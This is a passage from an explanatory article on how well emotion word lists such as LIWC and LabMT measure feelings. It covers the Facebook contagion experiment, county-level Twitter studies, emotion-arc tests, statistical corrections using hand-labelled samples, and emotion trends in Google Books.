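| Negative feelings | −0.09 | 0.15 |
| Pleasantness of mood | 0.22 | −0.28 |
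| Energy | 0.20 | −0.25 |
| Calmness | 0.22 | −0.20 |

All twelve coefficients have the expected sign and are statistically significant, but they are small. The recordings averaged 38 words, so one extra negative word raises the percentage of negative words by 2.6 points. In the model, that increase corresponds to a mood rating about 3 points lower on a scale from 1 to 100. A patient's rating could easily change by far more than that from one day to the next, so a doctor could not read much into a single recording. Hartnagel and colleagues see the method as a supplement to clinical sessions and describe their work as a pilot study.

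The procedure may also explain some of the agreement. Patients gave the ratings and recorded the video in response to the same prompt, so they may have repeated words from the questionnaire in the video.

Munin and colleagues compared several lexicons, including LIWC, EmoLex, ANEW and VADER, on three sets of texts. The table gives the range of correlations between the lexicons' valence measures and how positive people said they had felt.

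| Texts | Number | Self-report | Observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written accounts of rejecting someone socially | 602 | 0.07 to 0.20 | – |
| Spoken stories about very good or bad events | 193 | 0.51 to 0.64 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| A first video call with a stranger | 1,455 | −0.13 to 0.02 | – |
| Further calls with other strangers | 1,856 | −0.08 to 0.04 | – |

The correlations vary far more by kind of text than by lexicon, so a researcher who gets a weak result is unlikely to fix it by switching to another standard list.

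### Why the results differ

Text length doesn't explain the pattern. Word counts from the patients' 38-word recordings were related to mood, while counts from the strangers' conversations, at roughly 2,800 words per speaker, showed no relationship that held up in both sets of calls. The patients were describing their feelings, whereas strangers on a video call talk about their jobs and home towns, and those subjects mainly determine their words.

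The range of feelings matters as well. The speakers in the second row of the table told stories about the best and worst events they were willing to share, so the list only had to separate triumphs from disasters. The written accounts all concerned rejecting another person, which is rarely pleasant. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 across a wide range of feelings. If the spread of those feelings shrinks to a third and word use stays as noisy as before, the correlation falls to

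(0.6 / 3) / √((0.6 / 3)² + 1 − 0.6²) = 0.24

This is close to the results for the written accounts, although the two studies also differed in other ways. People feel a narrow range of emotions on most ordinary days, so results from dramatic stories are a poor guide to how well a list will track daily mood.

Munin and colleagues offer another explanation for the conversation results. A single rating afterwards may poorly describe a conversation of about half an hour, in which case the words could be the better measure. Memory may well play a part, but Sun and colleagues asked about a single hour and still found no link between words and ratings. Munin and colleagues also found that face-reading software rated people who used more positive words in these conversations as happier, with correlations of up to 0.26. Those people may have been enjoying themselves or just being polite, since people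 meeting a stranger often smile and say pleasant things whatever their mood.

Munin and colleagues conclude that word counts can be useful when researchers have no other measure of emotion. Their results support this best for people who have agreed to tell an emotional story. But researchers usually lack self-reports for unprompted posts, letters and conversations.

### The Facebook experiment

The best-known study to treat emotion words as evidence of feelings is an experiment that Facebook ran for a week in January 2012. It altered the News Feed, the stream of friends' posts shown when users open the site, for almost 700,000 users (Stark, 2018, *Algorithmic Psychometrics*). Facebook left out some posts containing a positive word for one group and some containing a negative word for another. Control groups had a similar share of posts left out at random. According to HIIG's *All the world's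 a laboratory*, LIWC classified the posts automatically and no researcher read them. The outcome measure was the percentage of positive and negative words in the users' own posts.

Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in 2014 as evidence of "emotional contagion", the spread of emotions from one person to another. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand than the control group. The group averages differed by a fiftieth of a standard deviation (Cohen's *d* = 0.02). If word use followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen user who saw fewer positive posts would have had a 50.6% chance of using a smaller share of positive words than a randomly chosen control user.

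The paper caused an outcry, mainly because Facebook had not asked the users for specific consent. Pew Research Center thought the controversy was obscuring how little the experiment had found. In BuzzFeed News' *Academics Question the Value of Facebook's Controversial Research*, the psychologist John Grohol objected that the researchers ignored LIWC's limitations and never gave users a mood questionnaire.

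Kramer and colleagues defended the measure by citing earlier studies in which LIWC's counts correlated with self-reported well-being. They also argued that small effects matter on a site with hundreds of millions of users. Because users were assigned to groups at random, LIWC makes the same mistakes in both, so counting *good* in "a good harvest" as positive emotion can't by itself create a difference between them. The experiment is therefore sound evidence that changing the feed changed the words people posted.

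A change in the words users post doesn't show that their feelings changed. A user whose friends seem to have no good news may feel just as cheerful as before but hesitate to post about a holiday. People also pick up subjects and phrases from what they read. Kramer and colleagues argued against mere imitation by noting that users who saw fewer negative posts also wrote slightly more positive words. Copying individual words can't explain that, but users adjusting their posts to their friends' apparent mood can. Kross and colleagues later found no link between LIWC counts and reported feelings on the same site, which further weakens the inference from words to feelings.

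A survey asking users how they felt would have addressed the question directly, but it would have had to be very large. If the effect on mood was also 0.02 standard deviations, researchers would need about 39,000 answers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Few researchers could collect that many, though Facebook could have. Galen Panger, who examined the experiment's validity as a doctoral candidate at Berkeley, calls for more experiments on Facebook and well-being that obtain informed consent and yield reliable results.

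### Happier words in less satisfied counties

Jaidka and colleagues compared word counts with self-reports at the level of US counties. They scored 1,208 counties using more than a billion tweets from 2009 to 2015 whose location was known, then checked the scores against 1.73 million answers to Gallup surveys from the same years. The surveys asked about life satisfaction, happiness, worry and sadness, and each county had at least 300 respondents.

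They tested LIWC's positive emotion list and LabMT, a list of about 10,000 very common words that people rated from sad to happy. In both cases, the counties with the happier language were less satisfied with life:

| Correlation across counties | LIWC positive emotion | LabMT |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | −0.21 | −0.27 |
| Income and education | −0.40 | −0.43 |
| Happiness, full list | −0.13 | −0.07 |
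| Happiness, misleading common words removed | 0.13 | 0.16 |

The words *lol*, *love* and *good* caused much of LIWC's error. They made up about a quarter of all matches on the positive list, and people used them more in counties with lower well-being and lower incomes. *Lol* can signal flirting, sarcasm or sympathy as well as amusement. Many of the misleading words were more common in the South and Southeast, so the list was partly measuring regional habits of speech. Removing the three words from LIWC, and fifteen from LabMT, including *you*, *my* and *me*, turned the correlations with happiness positive.

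The corrected figures are still small, since a correlation of 0.13 accounts for less than 2% of the variation between counties. They may also overstate how well the shortened lists work, because the researchers found the misleading words by checking them against the same surveys. A list built earlier from 402 less ambiguous words is better evidence that choosing words carefully helps, because its positive words correlated with well-being in the expected direction without this kind of correction.

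The negative lists worked as expected overall, though some of their words were misleading too. *Frustrating*, *embarrassing* and *critical* were more common in happier counties, probably because older and better-educated people use them more.

Income and education explain most of the reversal. Life satisfaction correlated with them at 0.59. A partial correlation estimates how two measures would be related if a third did not vary. For LIWC and life satisfaction, holding income and education constant, it is

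(−0.21 − (−0.40 × 0.59)) / √((1 − 0.40²) × (1 − 0.59²)) = 0.04

The same calculation for LabMT gives −0.02. After this adjustment, neither list's scores correlate much with life satisfaction. Jaidka and colleagues likewise found that controlling for income and education greatly weakened most of the associations. Neither reweighting the Twitter users and survey respondents to match each county's population nor comparing counties only within the same state changed the results much.

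The county result doesn't mean that unhappy individuals use more positive words. Among 2,321 Facebook users who answered the same survey questions, LIWC's positive words correlated with well-being at 0.04, which is weak but not negative. An invented example shows how both results can hold:

| County | Share of residents who are content | Positive words, content residents | Positive words, other residents | County average |
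|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer | 40% | 6% | 5% | 5.4% |
| Richer | 60% | 4% | 3% | 3.6% |

In both counties, content residents use more positive words than their less content neighbours. But people at every level of contentment use more positive words in the poorer county, so it scores higher even though its residents are less content overall.

Models trained on data did better than either list. Some were trained on sentences that people had labelled for emotion, and others on posts by people who had reported their life satisfaction. Scores from both kinds correlated with the survey results in the expected directions. Models trained directly on counties' tweets and Gallup results did best, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.64. The exception was worry, which none of the methods predicted well.

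The high figures come partly from words that have little to do with emotion. *Mortgages* predicts a more satisfied county because it is a sign of home ownership, and *taxes* because people with higher incomes mention them more. Jaidka and colleagues report that the directly trained models also captured differences in well-being that income and education do not explain. Such a model is useful for estimating well-being in a county with too few survey respondents, but it is less suited to detecting a sudden change in mood. If a town's main employer closed, residents could be miserable within a day, while their tweets about mortgages might stay the same for months.

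## What adding up many texts corrects and what it does not

The main defence of emotion lexicons is that their mistakes on single texts cancel out over many, because an angry tweet the list misses offsets a calm one it flags as angry. In *Best Practices*, Mohammad says lexicon counts can accurately show broad trends in a population's emotional state, though he advises treating them as one source of evidence among many.

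Lexicons are well known to perform poorly on single texts. In *Towards a Science of Human Stories*, Reagan (2017) used lexicons to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and their average F1 was only 0.42. The test was harsh because each sentence took its label from the whole review, so a sentence describing a murder counted as positive if the critic liked the film.

Longer texts gave better results. The Bing list scored 0.44 on sentences and 0.71 on whole reviews, which averaged 650 words. Reagan then combined reviews of the same kind to find how long the combined texts had to be for each lexicon to get 90% of them right. The Bing list needed about 4,550 words, LIWC 6,500 and ANEW 65,000.

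### Testing emotion arcs

An emotion arc is a curve of average emotion scores over time or over the course of a text. Teodorescu and Mohammad tested how well a lexicon reproduces such curves, using 18 datasets in nine languages. The texts included tweets, text messages, blog posts and sentences from film reviews, and people had already labelled each one for valence. The main test had four steps:

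1. Sort the texts in a dataset from the most negative to the most positive, according to the human labels.
2. Average the human labels of the first 100 texts, then of texts 2 to 101, and so on to the end. These averages form the true arc.
3. Average the lexicon's scores for the same groups of texts to get the predicted arc.
4. Subtract each arc's mean, divide by its standard deviation, and compare the two curves.

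They repeated this with groups, or windows, of 1 to 300 texts. In English, many correlations were already above 0.9 with 50 texts per window and rose to the high 0.90s with 100 or more. For the other languages, the researchers used machine translations of the English lexicon. An earlier version of the work, *Frustratingly Easy Sentiment Analysis of Text Streams* (Teodorescu and Mohammad, 2022), also covers separate emotions.

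| Tweets | Single texts | Windows of 200 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Valence, Arabic and Spanish | 0.40 to 0.50 | 0.98 to 0.99 |
| Valence, six African languages | mostly 0.1 to 0.2 | mid-0.90s |
| Anger, fear, joy and sadness, in English, Arabic and Spanish | 0.10 to 0.30 | mid-0.80s to high 0.90s |

Arcs for separate emotions were also better with a shorter word list. Valence arcs were usually best when they included every scored word, but the best anger arcs used only words with an anger score above about 0.75 out of 1.

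Teodorescu and Mohammad ran a second simulation to see how accurate a classifier must be. Their artificial classifier gave each tweet the right label a set share of the time and otherwise picked one of the six wrong labels at random. Even at 60% accuracy, its arcs correlated almost perfectly with the true ones in large windows. Because the simulation included only random mistakes, it shows only how fast those cancel.

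### What sorting the texts hides

The sorting explains much of the success. Suppose the lexicon's scores for single texts correlate with the human labels at c, and its errors are independent of one another. For windows of n texts, the correlation between the two arcs is then

correlation = √(c²v / (c²v + (1 − c²) / n))

Here v is the variance of the true window averages divided by the variance of single-text labels. It measures how much emotion changes from one window to the next. Sorting makes v almost 1, because one end of the arc contains only the most negative texts and the other end only the most positive. With c = 0.45 and n = 200, the formula gives 0.99, which is what the researchers found for Arabic and Spanish.

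Real months or weeks rarely differ that much. If the window averages vary only a fifth as much as single texts do, v is 0.04 and the correlation falls to 0.82. If the texts are in random order, v is about 1/n and the correlation is 0.45, no better than for single texts, because averaging shrinks the true differences between windows as fast as it shrinks the lexicon's errors. Teodorescu and Mohammad write that reordering a dataset leaves the correlation unchanged, but this can't be true of every order.

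In a further test, they drew tweets repeatedly from the same datasets to build streams with 200 peaks and 200 troughs of varying height and width. The correlations were consistently lower than for the sorted texts, especially in small windows, though still above 0.9 with 100 or more texts. The predicted curve sometimes overshot a peak or failed to reach it. A lexicon can therefore follow large swings in a few hundred texts, but it needs many more to follow small or brief changes.

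Sorting also separates texts written around the same time. Suppose a politician called Grace is in the news for one week, and the lexicon counts her name as a joy word. Some tweets about her are friendly and others hostile, so sorting scatters them along the arc, where they cause little error. In a real series they all fall in the same week and produce a false burst of joy. The arc tests provide little evidence about errors of this kind, which caused the apparent rise in anger in the September 11 pager messages.

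Standardising the arcs hides two further errors. A lexicon that scores every window 0.2 too high, or shows every change at half its true size, can still get a perfect correlation. That is acceptable for finding out whether valence rose or fell, but not for measuring by how much.

Teodorescu and Mohammad doubt that literary theorists would accept the average emotion of a novel's sentences as its true emotional arc, so their results do not settle the dispute over Syuzhet.

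Later studies do not always keep to the tested conditions. In *Emotion Granularity from Text*, Vishnubhotla, Teodorescu and colleagues (2024) compared Twitter users who had disclosed a mental health condition with a control group, measuring how closely each person's arcs for different emotions moved together. To support their method, they cite the good results with windows of 100 or more texts, but some of their own windows contain 100 or 500 words, roughly 6 or 29 tweets at about 17 words each. Averaging over thousands of users reduces the effect of noise in individual arcs on the comparison, but the arc tests do not show how accurate each arc is.

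### What the share of flagged passages measures

A simple formula shows which errors cancel. Let p be the true share of passages that express an emotion and r the program's recall. Let f be the false-match rate, the share of the other passages that the program flags anyway. The share it flags is then

m = p × r + (1 − p) × f

The first term counts the correct flags and the second the false ones. Suppose 4% of passages are angry, the program finds half of them, and it wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 passages, 400 are angry and the program flags 200 of those. It also flags 480 of the other 9,600. The flagged share is 6.8%, but only 200 of the 680 flagged passages, or 29%, are angry. Most flags are false even at a 5% false-match rate because there are 24 times as many passages without anger as with it.

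| | True share p | Recall r | False-match rate f | Flagged share m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4% | 50% | 5% | 6.8% |
| Anger doubles | 8% | 50% | 5% | 8.6% |
| False matches increase | 4% | 50% | 7% | 8.7% |

When anger doubles, the flagged share rises by only about a quarter. It rises by almost the same amount if anger stays constant but false matches become slightly more common, as might happen when people start discussing a film with *fury* in its title. Researchers therefore can't tell from the flagged share alone whether anger has increased.

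### Random and systematic errors

A larger corpus makes the flagged share more precise, but it does not bring it any closer to the true share. With the starting values above, and passages drawn independently, the two kinds of error compare as follows:

| Passages | 95% margin of random error | Flagged share minus true share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±4.9 points | 2.8 points |
| 10,000 | ±0.5 points | 2.8 points |
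| 1,000,000 | ±0.05 points | 2.8 points |

Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of passages, so a hundred times as many passages make it ten times smaller, but systematic error stays the same. In a small corpus, the wide margin of error gives researchers a reason to be careful. With a million passages, the margin is only a twentieth of a point, even if the program's result is off by 2.8 points.

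A systematic error does less harm to a comparison when it stays constant. If r and f are the same in two periods, the change in the flagged share equals the change in the true share multiplied by r − f, or 0.45 here, so the comparison gets the direction right but understates the size. A comparison goes wrong when r or f differs between the groups, as in the county study, where places with happier language tended to be less satisfied, even in a sample of more than a billion tweets.

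Reagan found similar errors in two decades of articles from *The New York Times*. He used six lexicons to rank the newspaper's 24 sections by how positive their language was. Four of them ranked the Society section, which is full of weddings and graduations, first. The MPQA lexicon ranked it 18th, partly because MPQA lists the stem *mar\** as negative. The stem matched 1,211 different words, and the most common were *married*, with 36,750 occurrences, and *marriage*, with 5,977. Adding more articles would not have corrected the error, because the stem would have matched the same words in them.

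The Bing list ranked the section 11th because it counts *miss* and *vice* as negative, and the Society pages use *Miss* as a title. Deleting those two words moved the section to second. Deleting five entries from MPQA moved it only from 18th to 15th.

### Recovering the true share

If a researcher knows r and f, the formula for the flagged share can be solved for p:

p = (m − f) / (r − f)

To find r and f, the researcher has people label a random sample of passages from the corpus and compares their labels with the program's flags. In the example, p = (6.8 − 5) / (50 − 5), which gives the correct 4%. Corrections like this are much older than computer analysis of text. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) cites a 1970 paper on screening for bacteria in urine among the earlier work it builds on.

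The weak point is the uncertainty in f. Suppose the readers label 1,000 passages and find 40 angry ones. The program flags 48 of the other 960, so the estimate of f is 5%, with a 95% margin of about 1.4 points. Across that range, the estimate of p falls from 6.9% if f is 3.6% to 0.9% if f is 6.4%. Each one-point increase in f therefore lowers the estimate of p by about two points. The estimate of recall adds further uncertainty because it rests on only 40 passages.

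The correction also fails if r and f come from a different corpus or year. A researcher who measures f in 2015 and applies it in 2025 assumes that false matches have not become more common, which may be what needs checking.

### Prediction-powered inference

In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) instead subtract the program's average error from its average. The program labels the whole corpus, and readers label a random sample. In the sample of 1,000, the program flags 68 passages and the readers mark 40, so the program's rate is 2.8 percentage points too high. Subtracting this from the program's 6.8% for the whole corpus gives 4%.

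The method makes no assumption about how the program works or how accurate it is. In its basic form, it does require the hand-labelled passages and the rest of the corpus to come from the same population. The 95% margin is

1.96 × √(D/n + F/N)

D is the variance of the difference between the program's label and the reader's, and n is the number of hand-labelled passages. F is the variance of the program's labels in the rest of the corpus, and N is the number of passages there. When N is very large, the second term is close to zero and the margin depends on D and n. Adding more texts then helps little, and narrowing the margin further requires better labels or more hand-labelled passages.

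When the program is poor, this correction can give a worse answer than ignoring the program. In the example, the lexicon mislabels 6.8% of passages (2% missed and 4.8% falsely flagged), while only 4% are angry. The corrected estimate is therefore noisier than a direct count of the angry passages in the sample. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) identifies this flaw in the original method and adapts the method to the quality of the predictions. For a simple share, the adapted method gives the lexicon's labels less weight when they agree poorly with the readers' labels.

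The following margins assume an emotion found in 4% of passages, 1,000 hand-labelled passages, and a very large corpus. The second program is hypothetical and more accurate than the first.

| Method | Lexicon (r = 50%, f = 5%) | Better program (r = 80%, f = 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-labelled sample alone | ±1.2 points | ±1.2 points |
| Solving for p with r and f | ±3.2 points | ±1.0 points |
| Subtracting the average error | ±1.6 points | ±0.8 points |
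| Subtracting with the best weight | ±1.1 points | ±0.8 points |

The lexicon adds very little here. With the best weight, it improves the estimate about as much as reading another 140 passages would, compared with about 1,500 for the better program. A researcher who can label a sample may therefore gain more from a language model than from a lexicon, and can correct the model's errors in the same way.

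### Design-based supervised learning

Researchers usually want more than a single share. They may ask, for example, whether anger in posts varies with the writer's age, and use a regression to find out. Egami and colleagues designed their method, design-based supervised learning, for such questions. It works like this:

1. The program labels every text in the corpus.
2. The researcher draws a random sample for people to label. Every text must have a known chance of selection above zero, but the chances can differ.
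3. A statistical model learns from the sample to predict the human label from the program's label and other information, such as the writer's age. The researcher divides the corpus into parts, and the model for each part learns only from hand-labelled texts in the others.
4. Each text gets a corrected value, which the regression then uses in place of a label.

The corrected value of a text that nobody read is simply the model's prediction. For a text that people read, it is

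prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of selection

Suppose a text had a 10% chance of being selected for a person to read, and the model's prediction is 0.3. If the reader found it angry, its corrected value is 0.3 + 0.7/0.1, or 7.3. If not, the value is 0.3 − 0.3/0.1, or −2.7. Neither number makes sense for a single text, but the values are right on average, even if the model is badly biased, because each text that people read stands in for about ten like it.

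Giving passages unequal chances of selection is useful when an emotion is rare. In the example with 10,000 passages, people could read all 680 flagged ones and a random twentieth of the other 9,320. They would find about 210 angry passages by reading about 1,150, while a simple random sample of that size would contain only 46. Dividing each passage's count by its chance of selection keeps the extra flagged passages from distorting the result.

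Even highly accurate labels need correction. In a simulated regression by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. Egami and colleagues also estimated how common each of six emotions was in about 500 texts. They labeled the texts with flan-ul2, an early open language model, and 70% of its labels were correct. Without correction, the 95% intervals contained the true share 67% of the time. With 100 human labels and the correction, they contained it 94% of the time.

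The uncorrected estimates were nevertheless slightly closer to the truth on average, with a typical error of 2.9 percentage points against 3.2. With so few human labels, the correction removed the bias but added noise. Its main benefit in that test was a margin of error that reflected the actual uncertainty. More human labels would reduce the noise but would not remove the bias in the uncorrected estimates.

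All of these methods treat the readers' labels as correct. If the readers miss irony or find one dialect angrier than another, the corrected result will contain the same mistake. A correction also makes the count match the emotion readers perceived, which may differ from what the writers felt.

### Finding the words behind a difference

A researcher with no hand-labelled sample can at least find out which words produced a result. A word shift graph does this for two texts by splitting the difference between their average scores into a contribution from each word:

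contribution = (share in text 2 − share in text 1) × (word's score − reference score)

A word's share is usually its share of the matched tokens, and the reference score is often the neutral point of the scale. Suppose *war* scores 2 on a scale from 1 to 9, where 5 is neutral, and rises from 0.1% to 0.3% of the matched tokens. Its contribution is 0.002 × (2 − 5), or −0.006. The contributions of all the words add up to exactly the difference between the two averages.

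The graph shows the words as horizontal bars, with the largest at the top. *Generalized Word Shift Graphs* (Gallagher, Frank and colleagues, 2020) uses colours to separate four cases. The second text can score higher because it has more positive words or fewer negative ones, and lower because it has fewer positive words or more negative ones. A fall in average valence might therefore come from a decline in holiday greetings, with no increase in unpleasant words.

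Gallagher and colleagues compared the two halves of *Moby Dick* using LabMT, the list of words rated from sad to happy. The averages differed by 0.09, and *cried*, *cry* and *coffin* were among the words that contributed most to the difference. In the novel, *cried* often means "said", and about a third of the uses of *coffin* are the surname Coffin. Without the three words, the difference was 0.07. When the researchers kept *coffin* and removed only its capitalised uses, the difference was 0.08.

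They also compared tweets sent from parks in 25 American cities with tweets sent elsewhere. The park tweets scored 0.12 higher, partly because they contained words such as *park*, *beach* and *zoo*, which people rate as pleasant but which may only give a location. Without such words, the difference was 0.10. In both cases the main result held, and removing the doubtful words showed how much they had contributed to it.

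Reagan, who used these graphs to find *mar\** and *miss*, calls it "indefensible" to use a lexicon without checking how individual words contribute. This is sound advice, but a graph of matched words can't show anger that the lexicon missed. It can also leave out most of the difference between the texts. When Gallagher and colleagues compared speeches by Lyndon Johnson and George W. Bush, the top fifty words accounted for only a little over a quarter of the total variation. Sensible words at the top of a graph are therefore reassuring, but they don't prove that the result is right.

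### What a rise in anger words supports

How strongly a researcher can word a conclusion depends on the evidence behind it.

| Conclusion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The use of anger words rose by 20% | the same list and the same formula in both periods |
| Posts that readers find angry became more common | a random sample from each period, labelled by people |
| People became angrier | evidence from outside the text, such as a survey |

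A 20% rise in anger words does not mean that anger rose by 20%. In the earlier example, such a rise takes the flagged share of posts from 6.8% to 8.2%. If recall and the false-match rate stayed the same, the true share of angry posts rose from 4% to 7%, an increase of about 75%. If instead the false-match rate rose from 5% to 6.4%, anger did not change. People may also have been no angrier but named their anger more openly, which would raise recall.

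The last conclusion in the table is the hardest to support. Mohammad's claim that lexicons can track a population's emotional state rests on the arc tests, which compared the lexicon with readers' labels and included no reports from the writers of how they felt.

Even the second conclusion can require labelling thousands of posts by hand. Suppose the true share of angry posts rises by a fifth, from 4% to 4.8%. A researcher using only hand-labelled samples would need about 10,300 posts from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Adding the lexicon from the example, with the best weight, would reduce that number by about an eighth. Adding the better program instead would reduce it by about three fifths.

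## Comparing periods, dialects and languages

Few researchers can afford thousands of hand-labelled posts, so most compare raw counts from two decades, two communities or two languages. That works only if the word list has the same recall and the same false-match rate in both corpora. With p, r and f again standing for the true share of emotional passages, recall and the false-match rate, the difference between two flagged shares splits exactly into three terms:

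difference = (r̄ − f̄) × Δp + p̄ × Δr + (1 − p̄) × Δf

Here Δ is the difference between the two corpora and a bar marks their average. Only the term with Δp reflects a difference in emotion, while the other two come from the word list.

When an emotion is rare, a difference in false-match rates between two corpora distorts the comparison far more than an equal difference in recall. Suppose 4% of passages are angry in both corpora. If recall is ten percentage points higher in one, the list flags an extra 0.4% of its passages. If the false-match rate is ten points higher, the list flags an extra 9.6%. Recall can easily differ by much more than ten points, though, especially between languages.

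### Words that change meaning

*Terrific* once meant terrifying, so a modern list that includes it as a joy word can count an old novel's description of a shipwreck as joyful, while a fear list that omits it will undercount the fear. *Gay* was an everyday word for cheerful in 1900, so its matches on a joy list are mostly correct in old books but mostly false in new ones. *Trauma* now covers milder events than it used to, so its count can rise while the events people describe become less severe.

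Vocabulary also changes over time. Victorian writers used *vexed* where modern writers use *annoyed*. A list with only the modern word has lower recall in the older books, so its counts will show a rise in annoyance even if writers expressed it equally often in both periods.

### Emotion words in a century of books

Acerbi, Lampos and colleagues (2013), in *The Expression of Emotions in 20th Century Books*, traced emotion words from 1900 to 2000 in Google Books, a collection of yearly word counts from about five million scanned volumes. They used the six WordNet-Affect lists, which ranged from 30 word stems for disgust to 224 for joy. For each year they divided the count of every stem by the count of *the*, averaged the results over the list, and converted the average M to a standard score:

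score = (M − mean of M over all years) / standard deviation of M over all years

Joy words were common relative to sadness words in the 1920s and the 1960s, and less so during the Second World War and from the 1970s. The First World War had no visible effect. Emotion words became less common over the century compared with a random sample of words, except for fear words, which declined at first but rose markedly from the 1970s.

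Like the standardised arcs, these scores don't show how large a change is, so a fall of two standard deviations could be a fall of 3% or 30%. The averaging also gives the most common stems most of the weight, so a change in the use of one frequent word can change the score for a whole category.

Acerbi and colleagues thought changes in vocabulary were unlikely to explain the decline, because their lists were modern and any bias should have favoured recent books. This is a good argument against missing words as the explanation, but a weaker one against false matches, which may have been more common in either the older or the newer books. The lists may also be less modern than they seem, because WordNet-Affect includes old-fashioned synonyms such as *vex*.

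### What Google Books contains

A comparison can also fail when the list works equally well in both periods if the mix of texts has changed. Suppose emotion words always make up 6% of the words in novels and 2% of those in scientific books. If novels shrink from half of the corpus to 30%, the overall share falls by a fifth, from 4% to 3.2%, although neither kind of book has changed.

Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015), in *Characterizing the Google Books corpus*, showed that scientific writing took up a growing part of the collection during the twentieth century. One sign is that *Figure* with a capital letter, as in a caption, became more common than *figure* in the 1960s. They also point out that the collection resembles a library with one copy of each book, so a bestseller counts no more than a book that nobody read, while a prolific author has a large influence on the word counts.

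Acerbi and colleagues had anticipated the problem of scientific books and found a similar decline in Google's separate fiction collection. But Pechenick and colleagues found that the first version of that collection also contained technical writing. Only the second version, from 2012, was largely free of it. Acerbi and colleagues appear to have used the first version, since the number of volumes they report matches it.

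Morin and Acerbi (*Birth of the cool*, 2016) therefore repeated the analysis with the 2012 fiction collection and two small sets of books whose titles and authors they knew. This time they used LIWC's positive and negative emotion lists.

| Books | Number | Years | Average share of emotion words | Change per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Books fiction, 2012 version | 307,527 | 1900–2000 | – | −0.4 points |
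| Bestselling British authors | 200 | 1696–1923 | 4.5% | −0.7 points |
| Sample from Project Gutenberg | 437 | 1725–1943 | 3.9% | −0.7 points |

In the two small sets, emotion words declined by about a sixth per century. Differences in the authors' age and sex, the length of the books and the richness of their vocabulary did not explain the decline. These results largely answer the objection about scientific books, but the small sets end in 1923 and 1943, so the evidence for later decades still comes only from Google.

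The new analysis also found that almost all of the decline was in positive words, while negative words showed little or no trend. Morin and Acerbi suggest that writers may have been returning to normal after the exuberance of the Romantic period. LIWC's positive list at the time mixed words of approval with words for feelings, so the decline could also reflect less praise and courtesy in the books.

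### The dispute over distorted thinking

In *Historical language records reveal a surge of cognitive distortions in recent decades* (2021), Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues asked whether whole societies can become more depressed. They searched more than 14 million books in English, Spanish and German for phrases that mark cognitive distortions, the inaccurate and overly negative ways of thinking that often accompany depression. Therapists and linguists had drawn up the list, which has 241 English phrases, including "everyone thinks", "still feels" and "I am a". The list works like an emotion lexicon and can fail in the same way.

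In books published in the United States, the phrases became less common for most of the century and reached their low point in 1978. Their frequency then rose faster and faster, to levels well above those of the Depression and both world wars. The increase began in 1984 in Spanish and in 2007 in German.

Bollen and colleagues counted the phrase "I am a" whatever followed it, so "I am a dentist" counted as well as "I am a loser". They did this partly because they had earlier found that people with depression used such phrases more often on social media. That finding does not carry over to books, because the phrase is more common in a memoir than in a chemistry textbook regardless of the author's state of mind.

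*Uncontrolled corpus composition drives an apparent surge in cognitive distortions* (Schmidt, Piantadosi and Mahowald, 2021) attributes the apparent surge to the mix of books in Google's book collection. Broadstreet's *Friends Don’t Let Friends Use Google NGrams* (2021) explains that Google scanned older books in libraries, whereas newer ones came from publishers under agreements with Google. The mix changed sharply around 2000 to include far more fiction. Publishers also sell reprints of very old books, which may be why *thou* and *thee* became more common around 2016.

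In their reply, *A robust surge of cognitive distortions in historical language*, Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues (2021) accepted that their phrases are about 43% more common in fiction than in English books overall. But they calculated that the growth of fiction would have raised the count by only 16% between 1980 and 2019, much less than the observed increase. When they removed all the counts that came from Google's fiction collection, the curve hardly changed. They also noted that in their original study, 10,000 sets of random phrases, drawn more heavily from recent books, had shown no such surge.

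The reply makes it unlikely that fiction alone produced the surge, but it does not rule out other changes in the mix of books, because subtracting fiction leaves memoirs, self-help books and other personal writing in the corpus. The random phrases do not rule them out either, because they come from every kind of book and need not become more common when personal writing replaces technical writing. However, the American increase began about twenty years before publishers became the main source of books, so that change cannot explain how the increase started. The surge in the books Google collected is probably real, but it is weak evidence that people became more depressed.

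*The rise and fall of rationality in language* scores English and Spanish books published since 1850 with the ANEW word list and a comparable Spanish list. It reports curves of much the same shape for positive sentiment, negative sentiment and arousal. More fiction or personal writing could increase all three at once, so the curves may partly reflect a change in the kinds of books included.

*Guideline for improving the reliability of Google Ngram studies* recommends using the fiction collection to check results from the full collection. This is useful if researchers choose the 2012 version or later, but a set of books with known titles is better.

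### Scores for one period or community

William Hamilton and colleagues published a method in 2016 for building a separate valence lexicon for each period or community. It computes the scores from the texts themselves:

1. Compute word vectors using only texts from that period or community.
2. Link each word to the words with the most similar vectors, and make the link stronger the more similar they are.
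3. Choose a few positive and negative seed words, such as *good* and *bad*, whose valence is unlikely to have changed.
4. Simulate a random walk from the positive seeds. At each step, the walk either follows a link, usually a strong one, or returns to a seed. Then do the same from the negative seeds.
5. Score each word by how often the two walks reach it.

If P is the share of steps at which the positive walk is on a word, and N is the same share for the negative walk, then

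score = P / (P + N)

Hamilton and colleagues give *pathetic* as an example of a word that became more negative. It used to describe something moving or passionate, and now usually describes something feeble. To illustrate with invented numbers, in texts from 1850 the positive walk might visit the word 6 times in 10,000 steps and the negative walk 4 times, for a score of 0.6. In modern texts the visits might be 2 and 8, for a score of 0.2. Hamilton and colleagues estimated that more than 5% of non-neutral English words switched between positive and negative over 150 years. The method can also distinguish between communities that exist at the same time. For example, *soft* is positive when it describes pyjamas but negative when it describes a defender in a football forum.

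These scores are hard to check because researchers usually have no human ratings for an earlier stage of a language, as Buechel, Rücker and Hahn (2020) note in *Learning and Evaluating Emotion Lexicons for 91 Languages*. A seed word that has changed meaning will also shift the scores of its neighbours. Each period's scores contain their own errors, so a difference between two periods may come from the lexicons. A trend is more convincing if it appears with both a fixed list and the period-specific lists.

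### Dialects and national varieties

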